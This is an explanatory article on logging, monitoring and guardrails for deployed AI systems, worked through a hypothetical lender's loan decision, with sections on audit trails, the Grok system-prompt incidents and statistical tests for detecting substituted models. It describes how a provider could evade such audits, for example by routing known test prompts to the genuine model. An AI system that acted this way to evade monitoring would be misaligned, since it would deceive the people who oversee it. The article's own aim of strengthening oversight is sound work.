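# Logging, monitoring and intervention in deployed AI systems

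## A deployed AI system and the three uses of its records

Organisations use AI systems to recommend who gets a loan, to draft medical notes and to carry out tasks through other software. Logging means recording what such a system received, what it produced and what people did with the result. Monitoring means analysing those records across many cases to find problems. Intervention means stopping or changing an output before it takes effect. All three depend on observability, the ability to work out from a system's records what it did and why. The *Observability primer* from OpenTelemetry, an open-source project for collecting such records, treats recording as sufficient when developers can investigate an unforeseen problem without first adding more.

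Records matter most for consequential decisions, meaning outputs or actions that materially affect a person, money, property or safety. The evidence is often split between a provider, which supplies the AI model or system, and a deployer, which uses it in its own work. For example, a bank that assesses loan applications by calling another company's language model over the internet is a deployer. The bank knows the customer and the outcome, while the provider runs the model and usually never learns whether the customer got the loan.

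### One loan application from start to finish

A hypothetical lender receives 10,000 loan applications a day. For each one, its software calls a provider's language model through an application programming interface (API) to get a recommendation to approve or decline. An underwriter, the employee responsible for the lending decision, then accepts or overrides the recommendation.

In application 4417, a self-employed electrician asks to borrow $20,000 for a van. The lender's software searches the lender's policy documents and fetches the five passages that best match the application, which are called the retrieved context. The software combines these passages with its standing instructions and the applicant's details to form the assembled context, which is everything the model receives for that call. The model returns a recommendation with a short reason. The software splits the answer into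 fields and displays them on the underwriter's screen. Six minutes later, the underwriter confirms the recommendation and the lender sends a letter.

Each step can leave a log record, a time-stamped entry describing one event, such as the search returning five passages at 09:14:07 or the model's answer arriving at 09:14:11. Entries from thousands of applications are stored together, and OpenTelemetry notes that a log line alone usually lacks context, such as where in the program it came from. A trace supplies that context by linking all the spans of one request, where a span is one timed step with a name and descriptive details. The trace for application 4417 has a root span that runs from receipt to decision, and five child spans for the search, the assembly of the context, the model call, the splitting of the answer and the underwriter's review. At six spans per application, the lender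 produces 60,000 a day.

A metric is a number aggregated over a period, such as the median duration of a model call in the past five minutes or the share of calls that ended in an error. Metrics take up little space and suit a dashboard, but they leave out individual cases, so nobody can recover the details of application 4417 from an average.

A trace can also omit what the model was sent and what it answered. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*, a specification still in development for recording model calls, requires the type of operation and the provider's name. It recommends recording the name of the model that answered and the number of tokens (the word fragments that models process). The messages sent to the model, its system instructions and its answer are all opt-in, and the conventions warn that the messages are likely to contain personal data. A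 lender that accepts the defaults could therefore have a trace of application 4417 that looks complete but contains neither the five passages nor the recommendation.

### Why the dashboard can be green while the recommendations are wrong

Suppose the lender changed its policy last month to require self-employed applicants to show one year of trading instead of two. The electrician has traded for 14 months. On Monday night an engineer rebuilds the search index and accidentally restores the passage containing the old rule. On Tuesday the search retrieves that passage for application 4417, and the model recommends a decline based on the old rule.

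Ordinary software monitoring raises no alarm. The search took a fifth of a second, the model call returned a success code, and the service was up all day. These measurements are accurate, but they only cover whether each step finished and how fast, and the fault is in the content of one passage. OpenTelemetry gives a similar example of a web shop that is up 100% of the time but doesn't always add the black shoes to the cart when a customer clicks on them.

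For the shop, a developer can write a test that clicks on black shoes and checks that the result is black shoes. A free-text recommendation is harder to test because it seldom has one expected wording. *What is AI observability?*, an IBM explainer (Robertson and Kosinski, 2025), notes that identical inputs can also yield different responses.

The gap widens with agents, AI systems that act through software tools. *Agent System Operations* (Wang, Pei and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that handles expense claims. Its trace shows every step completing successfully, from reading the receipt through classification and policy check to payment, but the agent has classified a sightseeing tour as a conference activity and reimbursed it. In the paper's other example, a patient asks to move a medical appointment but to keep the old slot until a new one is certain. The agent cancels first and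 then finds no free slot. Each tool call was valid and could return a success code, but the agent made the calls in the wrong order.

Wang and colleagues offer these as illustrations, but answers have also deteriorated in large live services. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes three infrastructure bugs that degraded the answers of the company's Claude models in August and early September 2025. One bug sent requests to servers set up for a different service. It affected 0.8% of requests to the Sonnet 4 model at first, and 16% in the worst hour, after a routine change to load balancing. The company's evaluations did not capture the decline users were reporting.

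Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces complaints about the company's coding tool in the spring of 2026 to three changes in the product around the model. One lowered the default setting for how much the model reasons. Another contained a bug that repeatedly deleted the model's earlier reasoning from the conversation. The API and the layer that runs the model were unaffected. Anthropic could not at first reproduce the problems through internal use or evaluations.

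Users reported the problem both times, but the lender cannot count on that. A programmer who uses a coding tool all day can tell when its output gets worse, whereas the electrician sees only one letter.

*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, distinguishes operational monitoring from functionality monitoring. Operational monitoring checks whether the service stays consistent across its infrastructure, while functionality monitoring checks whether the system continues to work as intended. The lender's green dashboard provides only operational monitoring.

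### Three depths

An organisation can use its records in three ways, which differ mainly in how close they come to the decision. A compliance log is a set of records kept to establish later what happened and whether people followed the rules. Monitoring is the analysis of many decisions, within minutes to weeks, to find problems. Real-time intervention is a check that can block, hold or change an output or action before it takes effect. An automatic check of this kind on inputs, outputs or tool calls is called a guardrail.

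| | Compliance log | Monitoring | Real-time intervention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who reads the record | Investigators, auditors, courts | Risk analysts and engineers | Software, sometimes with a person who releases held cases |
| How soon | Often months or years later | Minutes to weeks later | Before the output takes effect, often within seconds |
| How much it must cover | Every consequential decision, since nobody knows in advance which one will end in a dispute | Enough decisions in each group of interest to reveal a change | Every output of the kind the check is for, but only the data the check needs |
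| What it cannot do | Prevent harm, or draw attention to it | Settle an individual case, or spare the people whom the fault has already hit | Catch a problem that the check cannot recognise on the spot |

### The same applicant at each depth

Four months after the letter, the electrician complains. If the lender kept a full record, an investigator can open the trace for application 4417, read the five passages, spot the retired rule and connect it to the index rebuild the night before. Without the passages, the investigator would see a decline with a plausible reason and might well close the case.

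*Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) describes a similar scenario, in which a bank's mortgage assistant steers a customer towards an unsuitable product. The bank's reviewers need to know which model version was running, which prompt templates and settings it used, and who approved them. According to the paper, this information is scattered across experiment trackers, configuration files and email threads in many current deployments. The law requires some of this record-keeping. A lender that keeps full records for only a fraction of requests may have no record of application 4417, and even a complete log would reach the electrician four months late.

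Monitoring could have exposed the fault within a day if an analyst had broken down the decline rate by employment status. Suppose that 400 of the 10,000 daily applicants are self-employed, and that the lender normally declines 30% of every group. The retired passage raises the rate for the self-employed to 45%, which adds 60 declines a day but raises the overall rate only from 30% to 30.6%. That rise is hard to distinguish from chance, because the overall rate has a daily standard deviation of about 0.46 percentage points (√(0.3 × 0.7 / 10,000)). Among the 400 self-employed applicants, the standard deviation is about 2.3 points, so the 15-point jump is more than six times as large and can be seen on the first evening. An analyst who watched only the overall rate would need five or six days of data before the rise reached three standard deviations.

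Something similar happened at Upstart, an American lending marketplace that uses AI models to assess borrowers. Its conversion rate fell from 23.9% to 20.6% in one quarter after its model tightened credit in response to economic signals, according to American Banker's *Upstart stock drops as AI model 'overreacts' to macro signals* (2025). The chief executive acknowledged that the model was "overreacting". No single declined application could have revealed that, and the aggregate figure did not establish the cause. The company's technology chief blamed both real volatility and the model's design, an explanation that an analyst at the investment bank Jefferies found confusing.

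Judging whether recommendations are right is also difficult because the correct answers needed to check a deployed system often arrive late or never, a barrier that Rao and colleagues found in both the literature and their workshops. In lending, for example, the lender eventually learns whether an approved borrower repays or defaults, but it gets no repayment record for a declined applicant that would show the decline was wrong.

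A guardrail might have held the electrician's decision before the letter went out. The lender's software could compare each retrieved passage with the list of policies in force and hold any recommendation made with a retired policy in the context. That check is fast and takes little compute, but somebody has to anticipate the failure. A broader rule, holding every decline of a self-employed applicant for a second review, would not require knowing the cause. It would add 120 reviews on a normal day, and the second underwriter would still have to notice that the policy was out of date.

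Wang and colleagues tested how much the timing of an intervention matters by running an agent three times on each of 32 small tasks, such as order processing and configuration changes. In 72 of the 96 runs, they planted a wrong decision, for example the selection of the wrong order. Every change to an order left a permanent record, so the agent could correct the final state but could not erase the fact that it had changed the wrong order. Without intervention, the agent reached the right result in 25% of runs and avoided unsafe operations in 50%. Repair after the run ended raised the share of right results to 99%, but the share of runs without unsafe operations stayed at 50%. That share rose to 87.5% when a detector monitored each run and interrupted it at a confident sign of trouble. In the remaining failures, the agent had done something irreversible before the next check.

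The detector found all 72 faulty runs and raised no false alarms on the 24 clean ones. A lender should not expect the same accuracy on faults that nobody planted. The result for late repair applies more readily to a lender because it follows from the harm being irreversible. The lender can reverse a decline after four months, but by then the electrician may have lost the van and the work that depended on it.

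### An earlier scheme

*Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) gives an older three-part division, meant to help governments and companies know where, why, how and by whom agents are used. Agent identifiers mark an agent's outputs to show other parties whether an agent is involved and possibly which one. Real-time monitoring analyses an agent's activity as it happens, so that someone can flag or filter it. Activity logs record certain inputs and outputs, so that investigators can later trace an incident to its source.

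Chan and colleagues use "real-time monitoring" for something close to what is now called real-time intervention. One of their examples is pausing a suspicious action until the user confirms it, much as a bank suspends an account when it suspects fraud. They also stress that it needs no stored logs. A messaging service can delete a harmful message instantly without keeping an archive of chats. Similarly, the lender could have excellent guardrails but no compliance log, and would then be unable to show later what it had blocked.

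Chan and colleagues include analysis across many decisions among the uses of activity logs, without giving it a separate heading. They recommend it for harms that are slow or diffuse, such as bias in a hiring agent that shows only across many companies. Identifiers have no counterpart among the three depths because they mainly serve outsiders, such as a bank that receives a payment request from a customer's agent, whereas the lender already knows which system it is running. Chan and colleagues also use "deployer" differently, for whoever operates an AI system and serves it to users, which can include the company that offers the lender its model.

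The three depths are also a way of sorting practices, not a standard. After three workshops and a review of 87 papers, Rao and colleagues found that common terminology was only beginning to form. Their scheme sorts monitoring by subject into six categories: functionality, operations, human factors, security, compliance and large-scale impacts. They list the relationship between monitoring and auditing among the open questions. The two also overlap in practice. For example, a lender whose auditors reread the previous week's declined applications every Monday is using its compliance log for monitoring.

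## Recording which model and configuration ran

An investigator who opens the trace for application 4417 first has to establish which system produced the recommendation. The model's name is not enough, because the lender's software also sent standing instructions, searched an index of policy documents and applied settings that control how the model picks its words. Any of these can change while the model stays the same. The configuration is the whole set of versioned settings around the model.

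A model's name doesn't always identify the version that ran. Providers commonly offer a model under both a dated snapshot name and an alias. A snapshot name such as gpt-4-0613 refers to one fixed release, while an alias such as gpt-4 refers to whichever snapshot the provider currently assigns to it. If the lender's code requests the alias, the provider can switch the model without any change at the lender. A lender that logs only the requested name will have the same entry before and after the switch. OpenTelemetry's conventions have separate fields for the requested model and the model that generated the response, with gpt-4 and gpt-4-0613 as examples.

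### What to record for each call

The fields below identify what ran. The entries for application 4417 are invented.

| Field | Entry for application 4417 | A change that the field would reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Requested model | advisor-2 | The lender's engineers move to another model |
| Served model | advisor-2-2026-08-14 | The provider points the alias at a newer snapshot |
| Prompt template | Version 31, hash 9f2c… | Somebody edits the standing instructions |
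| Sampling settings | Temperature 0, limit of 400 tokens | Answers become more varied, or stop too early |
| Search index | Build of Monday, 23:40 | A rebuild restores a retired policy |
| Tool descriptions | None | A new wording leads an agent to pick a different tool |
| Guardrails | Policy check, version 6 | A check becomes looser or stops running |
| Feature flags | Short reasons: on | Some applicants get a new version and others do not |

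Temperature controls how often the model picks a token other than the most probable one. At zero, it always picks the most probable. A feature flag is a switch that turns a new version on for some users. A hash is a short string computed from a text, and any edit to the text produces a different hash. The lender needs the hash as well as the version number because a person assigns the number and can forget to change it after an edit.

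OpenTelemetry's fields for a model call cover the sampling settings well. System instructions and tool descriptions are opt-in, the latter because they can be large. OpenTelemetry has no fields for the versions of the prompt template, search index or guardrails, so the lender has to add its own. It can log less data by storing each configuration once and writing only its hash into each trace. The feature flags still have to go into every trace, because two people who apply in the same minute may get different versions.

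In the electrician's case, the index build is the only field that differs between Monday's applications and Tuesday's. An investigator can use that field to find the rebuild in one query.

### Grok's instructions in 2025

In May 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok began answering unrelated questions on X with claims of "white genocide" in South Africa. In a statement reproduced by VentureBeat, xAI blamed an unauthorised change to Grok's system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives with every conversation. It said someone had bypassed code review to make the change at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May, but gave no names or technical details. xAI had also blamed an unauthorised change for an incident in February, according to The Decoder (2025).

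According to this account, the model had not changed, so a log containing only its name would have looked normal throughout. A log with a hash of the instructions would have shown a new value from the first reply after 3:15, and that value would not have matched any approved version.

xAI promised to publish Grok's prompts on GitHub, a site for sharing code, and to check prompt changes more strictly. In July the bot posted antisemitic remarks. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"* reports that the company again blamed the system prompt and not the underlying model. This time the cause was an update to upstream code, which brought in a set of deprecated instructions and stayed live for 16 hours, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025).

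The published prompts were no help in reconstructing this. The software developer Simon Willison searched their published history for one of the sentences that xAI had blamed and did not find it. In *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, he criticised the company for updating the repository by hand and urged it to publish each new prompt automatically on deployment.

The lender could make a similar mistake by hashing the template file when it releases a new version, because code that runs later can still add or remove instructions. The lender should instead hash the instructions as the software sends them, leaving out the applicant's details, which differ every time.

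### Linking a version to its approval

A hash can show that the instructions changed and when, but not whether anybody was entitled to change them. Ojewale and colleagues propose an audit trail that keeps both kinds of fact in one chronological record. Software records technical events, such as the end of a training run or a change to the live configuration, and people record three types of governance event. An approval authorises something such as a dataset or a release. A risk waiver permits a departure from the standard controls for a limited time or scope. An attestation is a formal statement, for example that the organisation holds a licence for its training data. Each governance event includes the person responsible, the reason and any conditions.

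Every event also has a time, an actor and fields for the model, dataset and deployment concerned. Each event links to the previous one, which makes later tampering detectable. A reviewer can use the shared identifiers to trace a version to the decision behind it. An organisation can add stricter rules, such as requiring approval before any deployment is completed. A similar rule for prompt changes would have flagged the Grok change of 14 May as unapproved.

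Ojewale and colleagues describe the bank's mortgage assistant, which they call BankGPT. The bank buys access to a base model and fine-tunes it, or trains it further, on customer service transcripts and its own mortgage policies. Before this, a model risk committee approves the base model and the data. Engineers then write the prompt templates, connect the product catalogue and use a feature flag to release the assistant to some web and mobile customers. Loan officers still make the lending decisions. The complaint about the unsuitable mortgage arrives months later.

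The reviewers first filter this deployment's trail to entries from around the date of the conversation. The rollout events show which groups of customers had access at the time. The last configuration event before the conversation records the prompt template, the sampling settings and the connection to the catalogue. The reviewers can use the model's identifier to find the fine-tuning run, its data and the evaluation results at sign-off. The approvals and waivers show who accepted those results and on what conditions.

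Suppose the committee had approved the assistant only for explaining products. An engineer later released a template that had it recommend them too, under a waiver that expired in March. If the conversation took place in April, the reviewers have found a template in use without permission.

They have not yet found out why the customer got bad advice, since the old template might have produced the same answer. Ojewale and colleagues acknowledge that the trail gives the order of events but not their causes, so the bank still has to analyse its logs and interview staff. They have also built a small open-source library, which shows that recording such events takes little extra code. They leave it to future studies to test whether investigators reach better conclusions with a trail.

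The audit trail is weakest where the bank relies on its provider. Ojewale and colleagues suggest that a provider unwilling to share its logs could publish signed references to them, with version identifiers and hashes. Until providers do this, the bank's entry for the base model depends on the name the provider reports.

### When the served model differs from its label

The model name a provider reports can be wrong. The provider may save money by answering with a smaller model or a quantised copy, which stores the model's weights at lower numerical precision. It may also send requests to another version when its servers are busy. Even when the name is right, the provider may have implemented a sampling setting incorrectly. The response may not record any of this, so researchers have developed tests that use only the answers.

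An early design came from Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*. The auditor takes about 25 prompts and collects an average of 10 completions for each from the provider's API. The auditor then collects as many from a reference copy of the model and counts, for any two completions of the same prompt, the positions at which they have the same token. If both sources run the same model, completions should agree as often across the two sources as within each one. The test statistic is

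D = E[k(x, x′)] + E[k(y, y′)] − 2E[k(x, y)],

where x and x′ come from the reference, y and y′ come from the API, and k is the number of matching positions. D is zero on average when the sources are identical. To see how large it can get by chance, the auditor repeatedly draws both samples from the reference.

In simulations with a false-alarm rate of 5%, the test had a median power (the probability of flagging a source that really differs) of 77.4% against quantised and watermarked models. In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues then tested 31 commercial endpoints for four of Meta's Llama models, where an endpoint is one model as served by one company. Each audit cost less than $1, and they flagged 11 endpoints. Some of these differed more from Meta's published weights than an entirely different model would have. A flag shows that the output differs, which could be due to an error in the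 provider's software or to a cheaper model.

A provider trying to hide a substitution can make it much harder to detect. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, mixed answers from a quantised model into those of the original. When a fifth of the answers came from the quantised model, the test of Gao and colleagues did no better than chance. Text classifiers trained to tell quantised models from their originals were about 50% accurate, about the same as guessing. Asking the model to identify itself was also unreliable, because its answer might include its family name but seldom its size or precision. A provider could also recognise well-known test questions and send only those to the original model.

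Cai and colleagues found stronger evidence in log probabilities, which record the probability the model assigned to each token. However, the provider has to disclose them, and the auditor needs a reference copy of the model. The most robust option they discuss is a trusted execution environment, a protected area of the processor that can certify which software and weights ran. In their benchmark with 64 simultaneous requests, it reduced throughput by about 3% and lengthened the wait for the first token by 16%. The provider also has to be willing to offer it.

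Later tests are designed to extract more information from ordinary traffic. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) describes a test that needs only one API answer per prompt, which the auditor ranks among the genuine model's answers to the same prompt. If the API runs that model, every rank is equally likely. The paper evaluates the test on quantised, fine-tuned and fully replaced models.

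Honest providers complicate all of this, because they too choose different temperatures, add default instructions or penalise repeated words, often without documenting it. Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, designed a test that allows for such choices. They run each answer through the claimed model and calculate

z = Σ(sₜ − Hₜ) / √Σσₜ²,

where sₜ measures how surprising token t is to the model, and Hₜ and σₜ² are the mean and variance expected of that measure. An honest change of settings shifts the scores of the whole batch, so the auditor first fits the temperature that brings them back to an average of about zero. A substitute model leaves individual answers that remain odd. The auditor counts those with z above 3 and compares the count with a threshold set from 16 to 19 legitimate configurations.

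On 26 honest endpoints, the false-alarm rate never exceeded 6.9%. Mei and colleagues then simulated a provider that swaps the model for 10% of requests. With 200 requests, the test had a power of at least 69% in 13 of 16 settings. The two older tests, when adjusted to tolerate the same variation among honest endpoints, had a power of zero on the short answers used for the comparison. However, the new test almost never caught the previous release of the same model when that release came from the developer's own platform and wrote long answers. In 79% to 99% of audits, it also flagged an endpoint whose provider had disclosed that it adds its own system prompt. A deployer that gets such a result still has to find out whether the model or the instructions differ.

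The clearest evidence of substitution in practice comes from "shadow APIs", unofficial resellers that offer access to well-known models in regions where the makers do not sell them. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) found 17 such services used in 187 research papers. They tested 24 endpoints from three of the services with a fingerprinting tool, which compares answers to set questions with those of known models. Eleven endpoints (45.83%) failed. Two sold as GPT-5, for example, most resembled GLM-4-9B, a small open model. The tool wrongly flagged 3% of honest cases and missed 5% of substitutions when the researchers tried it on endpoints whose models they knew.

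The fingerprint correctly identified Gemini 2.5 Flash at all three services, but the model's accuracy on a set of medical examination questions was about 37% there, compared with 83.82% through Google's own API. Although Zhang and colleagues could not establish the cause, a correct model name in the log would have been poor evidence of how the services behaved.

These figures are not an estimate for a lender that buys directly from a model's maker. Such a lender also has fewer tests available, because the makers of many leading models do not release the weights. It can still use a variant that Gao and colleagues describe, which compares the API's current answers with its earlier ones. The lender would send a fixed set of prompts on the day it approves the system, keep the answers, and send the same prompts again every week. If the new answers differed significantly from the originals, the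 lender would know that something had changed at the provider, but not what.

### Running a logged request again

A lender may be unable to regenerate an answer even if it has recorded the full configuration and everything the model received. At a temperature above zero, the model picks tokens partly at random. Sending the same seed, a number that starts the random sequence, only makes the same result "more likely", according to OpenTelemetry. The answer can change even at temperature zero.

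*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by the AI company Thinking Machines in September 2025, describes an experiment with an open model, Qwen3-235B. The researchers sent the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the next token, 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". The responses diverged further after that.

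The cause is how computers round numbers. Adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, because the 0.1 is lost in rounding, but subtracting 10²⁰ from itself and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1. The order of additions therefore affects the result. A server processes requests from many customers in batches, and the batch size determines how the chip divides up the sums, which changes the order of additions. When two tokens are almost equally probable, a tiny difference can change which one is more probable, and the rest of the output then builds on the new token. Customers can't control this because the batch size depends on how many other people are using the service.

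Thinking Machines rewrote the relevant calculations so that the order of additions stays the same for every batch size. All 1,000 answers were then identical. In a speed test with a smaller model, 1,000 short answers took 26 seconds with the standard software, 55 seconds with the first version of the fix and 42 seconds with an improved one. The improved version took about 60% longer than the standard software, but the company had not yet put much work into optimising it. The fix has to run on the server, so a lender that uses a provider's API cannot apply it. Different chips or software versions can also change the result, so a lender that runs its own model would have to record those too.

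A mismatch on replay is therefore weak evidence that a log is false. If the record contained one of the eight "New York City" answers, a reviewer who reran the request would see "Queens" about 99% of the time. The full text would rarely match exactly. The most common of the 80 distinct answers came up only 78 times, so a single rerun would reproduce any given answer at most about 8% of the time. The lender's answers are shorter, and rerunning a clear decline would probably produce another decline. The recommendation is most likely to change in borderline cases, where approval and decline are almost equally probable.

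Replay is more useful for finding causes, which an audit trail cannot establish. The lender could run application 4417 a hundred times with the retired policy passage and a hundred times with the current one, keeping everything else the same. If 96 runs with the retired passage end in a decline and only five with the current one do, the passage very probably explains the recommendation. The experiment requires the stored passages and the same model snapshot, which the provider may have withdrawn by the time of the complaint. It also gives only the probability of a decline, so the lender needs to have kept the original answer to know what the model returned at 09:14:11.

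## Recording the prompt and the retrieved context

Replaying application 4417 requires the exact input that the model received. The electrician supplied only a small part of it, a completed form and a sentence about needing a van, and the lender's software added the rest.

### What the lender loses by logging only the application

Suppose the lender keeps only the form and the model's answer. Four months later, the investigator reads that a self-employed applicant with 14 months of trading asked for $20,000, and that the model recommended declining the application because the trading history was too short. The policy in force requires one year. The investigator would probably conclude that the model had failed to follow the policy. The lender might then rewrite the model's instructions or switch models, but the retired passage would still be in the index.

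The form also can't reveal a fault in how the software filled in the template. If a bug had turned 14 months into 4, the form would still contain the right figure. The lender should therefore copy the request as it leaves the software, after any long passages have been trimmed. OpenTelemetry's conventions require recorded messages to be in the order the application sent them, but they allow recording tools to filter or shorten the text, so a shortened copy could lack the sentence that decided the case.

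Even a complete copy of the request may not show the exact context the model received. Some services keep the conversation on their own servers, so the application may send only the newest message and an identifier. A provider may also add its own instructions, and the software around an agent may summarise or drop earlier steps.

A lender can roughly check whether its copy of the input is complete by comparing the copy's length with the number of input tokens the provider reports. If the copy comes to 2,310 tokens and the provider reports 3,400, the copy is probably incomplete. However, providers count tokens differently. Holloran (2026) points out in *Tracing LLM Calls with OpenTelemetry* that OpenAI's figure includes tokens served from a cache of previously processed text, while Anthropic reports those tokens separately from its basic figure. A lender has to add Anthropic's figures together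 before comparing the total with its own copy.

### A sample record

Many systems also rewrite the user's words into a search query, and the rewritten version determines what the search finds. An invented record of the input for application 4417 could look like this:

| Part of the record | Entry for application 4417 |
|---|---|
| Applicant's details | $20,000 for a van; self-employed; 14 months of trading |
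| Standing instructions | Template version 31, hash 9f2c… |
| Search query as rewritten | "minimum trading period self-employed vehicle loan" |
| Filters | Lending policies only; no filter on effective date |
| Search index and embedding model | Build of Monday, 23:40; embed-1 |
| Order of the parts | Instructions, passages 1 to 5, applicant's details |
| Full context | 2,310 tokens, hash c07e… |

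The search scored a longer list of candidates and passed on the best five. The lender records the first few that missed the cut as well:

| Rank | Document and passage | Version | Score | Hash | In the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Self-employed applicants, passage 3 | 6 | 0.91 | 71ad… | Yes |
| 2 | Vehicle loans, passage 1 | 4 | 0.88 | e530… | Yes |
| 3 | Proof of income, passage 2 | 9 | 0.84 | 0b9c… | Yes |
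| 4 | Affordability, passage 5 | 12 | 0.80 | a2f7… | Yes |
| 5 | Loan limits, passage 2 | 3 | 0.79 | 5d16… | Yes |
| 6 | Existing debts, passage 4 | 5 | 0.78 | c883… | No |

The fault is in the first row. The current policy on self-employed applicants is version 7, but Monday's rebuild replaced it with version 6 in the index. Correcting the effective dates in the index could prevent this, because a filter on those dates would then exclude retired policies.

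OpenTelemetry's conventions cover only part of this. They define a span for the search, with opt-in fields for the query text and the retrieved documents. Each document entry should have at least an identifier and a relevance score. The Python helper package from OpenTelemetry (2026) accepts only those two properties for each document. The lender has to add its own fields for the filters, the document versions, the passage text and whether each passage entered the prompt.

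### Storing the text or a pointer to it

The lender could record only an identifier and a hash instead of the passage text. These take up far less space, and they work as long as nobody changes the document.

Suppose the trace contains only "Self-employed applicants, passage 3" and the hash 71ad…. The investigator opens the document and finds the one-year rule, but the passage's hash is different, so the model must have received some other wording. That wording can't be computed from the old hash. If a copy turned up in a backup, the investigator could hash it and check for a match. If the document has been deleted and no copy survives, the investigator has nothing to compare with the hash.

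A document's version number helps if the document system keeps every old version. However, the model receives passages that software cuts from documents. If an engineer changes the passage length, passage 3 of version 6 may begin and end in different places.

Content-addressed storage preserves the exact text without copying it into every trace. The lender's software hashes each passage, saves the text under that hash if it is not already stored, and records only the hash in the trace. When somebody edits the policy, the new wording gets a new hash and entry, and the old entry stays unchanged.

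This saves space because the same passages recur across prompts. The lender's 10,000 applications put 50,000 passages into prompts every day, but if its policy library has 1,200 passages, the store needs at most 1,200 entries for them, plus one for each later edit. OpenTelemetry's Python tools use the same method for standing instructions. They name the uploaded file after the hash of the instructions and check whether a file with that name already exists.

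Applicants' details differ every time, so storing the whole context as a single text would save no space. The lender has to store the instructions, each passage and the applicant's details as separate entries and record the order in which the software joined them. An investigator can then rebuild the prompt and compare its hash with c07e…. The hashes will match only if every character is the same.

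The lender also has to keep each passage for as long as any trace refers to it. A clean-up job that deletes texts more than a year old could remove a passage that the software first saved 13 months ago but put into a prompt yesterday.

### Whether a repeated search finds the same passages

An investigator without the stored passages might try running the search again. Many systems use vector search, in which an embedding model turns each passage and the query into a list of numbers. The search returns the passages whose numbers are closest to the query's. Comparing the query with every passage is slow in a large collection, so many databases use an approximate method that checks only some passages. A common one, HNSW, links each passage to some of its neighbours and follows the links towards the query.

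Approximate search can be repeatable under controlled conditions. In *On The Reproducibility Limitations of RAG Systems*, Wang, Tallent and colleagues (2025) tested six index configurations in FAISS, a software library for vector search. They built each index five times from the same stored embeddings, with fixed random seeds, and ran the same queries. The queries returned the same documents in the same order every time. Running the search on a graphics processor or spreading it across four machines made no difference.

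The results changed when the collection grew. Wang, Tallent and colleagues indexed about 7,920 documents, ran 100 queries, added about 1,980 documents and ran the queries again. On average, about 80% of the original top 50 results remained, and they kept their relative order. For individual queries on an HNSW index, the share ranged from 64% to 92%. The change was probably due to the new documents rather than the approximate search. They made up a fifth of the enlarged collection, so they would fill about a fifth of the top 50 in an exact search too if they were as relevant as the old ones.

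Changing the embedding model had a larger effect. Wang, Tallent and colleagues compared three models using exact search, and any two shared 43% to 54% of their top 50 results on average. A lender that upgrades its embedding model may therefore be unable to reproduce earlier searches even if its policies haven't changed.

Users of live databases have reported less stable results. In *Search results consistency with vector search* (2025), a user of the Solr search software describes a query that matched from 8 to 111 documents depending on which copy of the index answered it, even though all the copies had the same documents and embeddings. A user of the Weaviate database reports in *Non deterministic vector search return* that about 10 to 15 of 1,000 results differed between two identical searches of some 17 million embeddings. A third user reports in *Recurring searches with the same request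 for dense_vector exhibit consistency issues* that an Elasticsearch index with no copies and no new data coming in gave inconsistent results in three versions of the software but not in an earlier one.

These individual complaints don't establish how common the problem is. They are compatible with the controlled tests, because a live database may lack the fixed seeds and identical builds that Wang, Tallent and colleagues used. The Solr user suspected that each copy had built its own HNSW links. *What Affects Vector Search Results*, part of the database maker RavenDB's documentation, describes a similar effect, in which two databases with the same documents may return different results if the documents were added in different orders.

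In the electrician's case, even a perfectly repeatable search would mislead the investigator if an engineer had since corrected the index. The search would return the one-year rule, and the decline would again look like the model's mistake.

### Finding the cause of the wrong decline

Suppose the model's stated reason for declining application 4417 was "trading history too short". The retrieval system could have returned an outdated passage or missed a relevant one, or the model could have misread the text. The form, the model's name and the success codes would be the same in all three cases.

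If the search supplied an outdated passage, the stored prompt contains the two-year rule and the model applied it correctly. The lender has to repair the index and find the other people affected. It can search its traces for the hash 71ad… to find them.

If the search missed the relevant passage, the prompt contains no rule on trading periods for the self-employed. The model may have relied on a general remark about stable income or on something it learned in training. If the list of candidates shows that the right passage ranked just below the cutoff, the lender could include more passages in the prompt. If the passage is not on the list, the rewritten query may have left out the word "self-employed", or a filter may have excluded the document.

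If the model misread the passage, the prompt contains both the one-year rule and the figure of 14 months. The lender should then look at the model and the instructions, since the search found the right passage.

Identifiers alone would not reliably distinguish these cases. A version number can show that a document was retired. But if the software had cut off the current passage just before the sentence with the one-year rule, the identifier and version would both be correct, and the case would look like a misreading.

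The recorded text may not show which passage caused the recommendation. For example, if the rebuild had added the retired passage without removing its replacement, the prompt might contain both the old rule and the new one. The lender could then remove each passage in turn, replay the application many times, and see which removal changes the recommendation.

### Where OpenTelemetry puts prompt content

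OpenTelemetry's conventions leave prompts out by default because of cost and regulation, and because an organisation may want different people to have access to operational data and user data. A lender that opts in can put the content on the span, in a separate event or in external storage.

Content on the span is the easiest to use because an engineer sees the prompt next to the timings. But everyone with access to the traces can read it, and size limits apply, according to *How OpenTelemetry Traces LLM Calls, Agent Reasoning, and MCP Tools*, a guide by the database vendor Greptime. A separate event contains the same messages in a structured form, and the lender can store it under different rules from the trace. *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Wang, 2026) notes that the event is not yet available in every programming language.

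With external storage, the trace contains only a reference to the content. OpenTelemetry recommends this for production systems with large volumes or sensitive data, so it suits the lender best. One option is a content-addressed store. OpenTelemetry's *OpenAI Instrumentation* describes a tool that uploads prompts and answers and records their addresses as fields in the telemetry. Google Cloud's *Collect and view multimodal prompts and responses* describes a setup that puts the references in a log entry.

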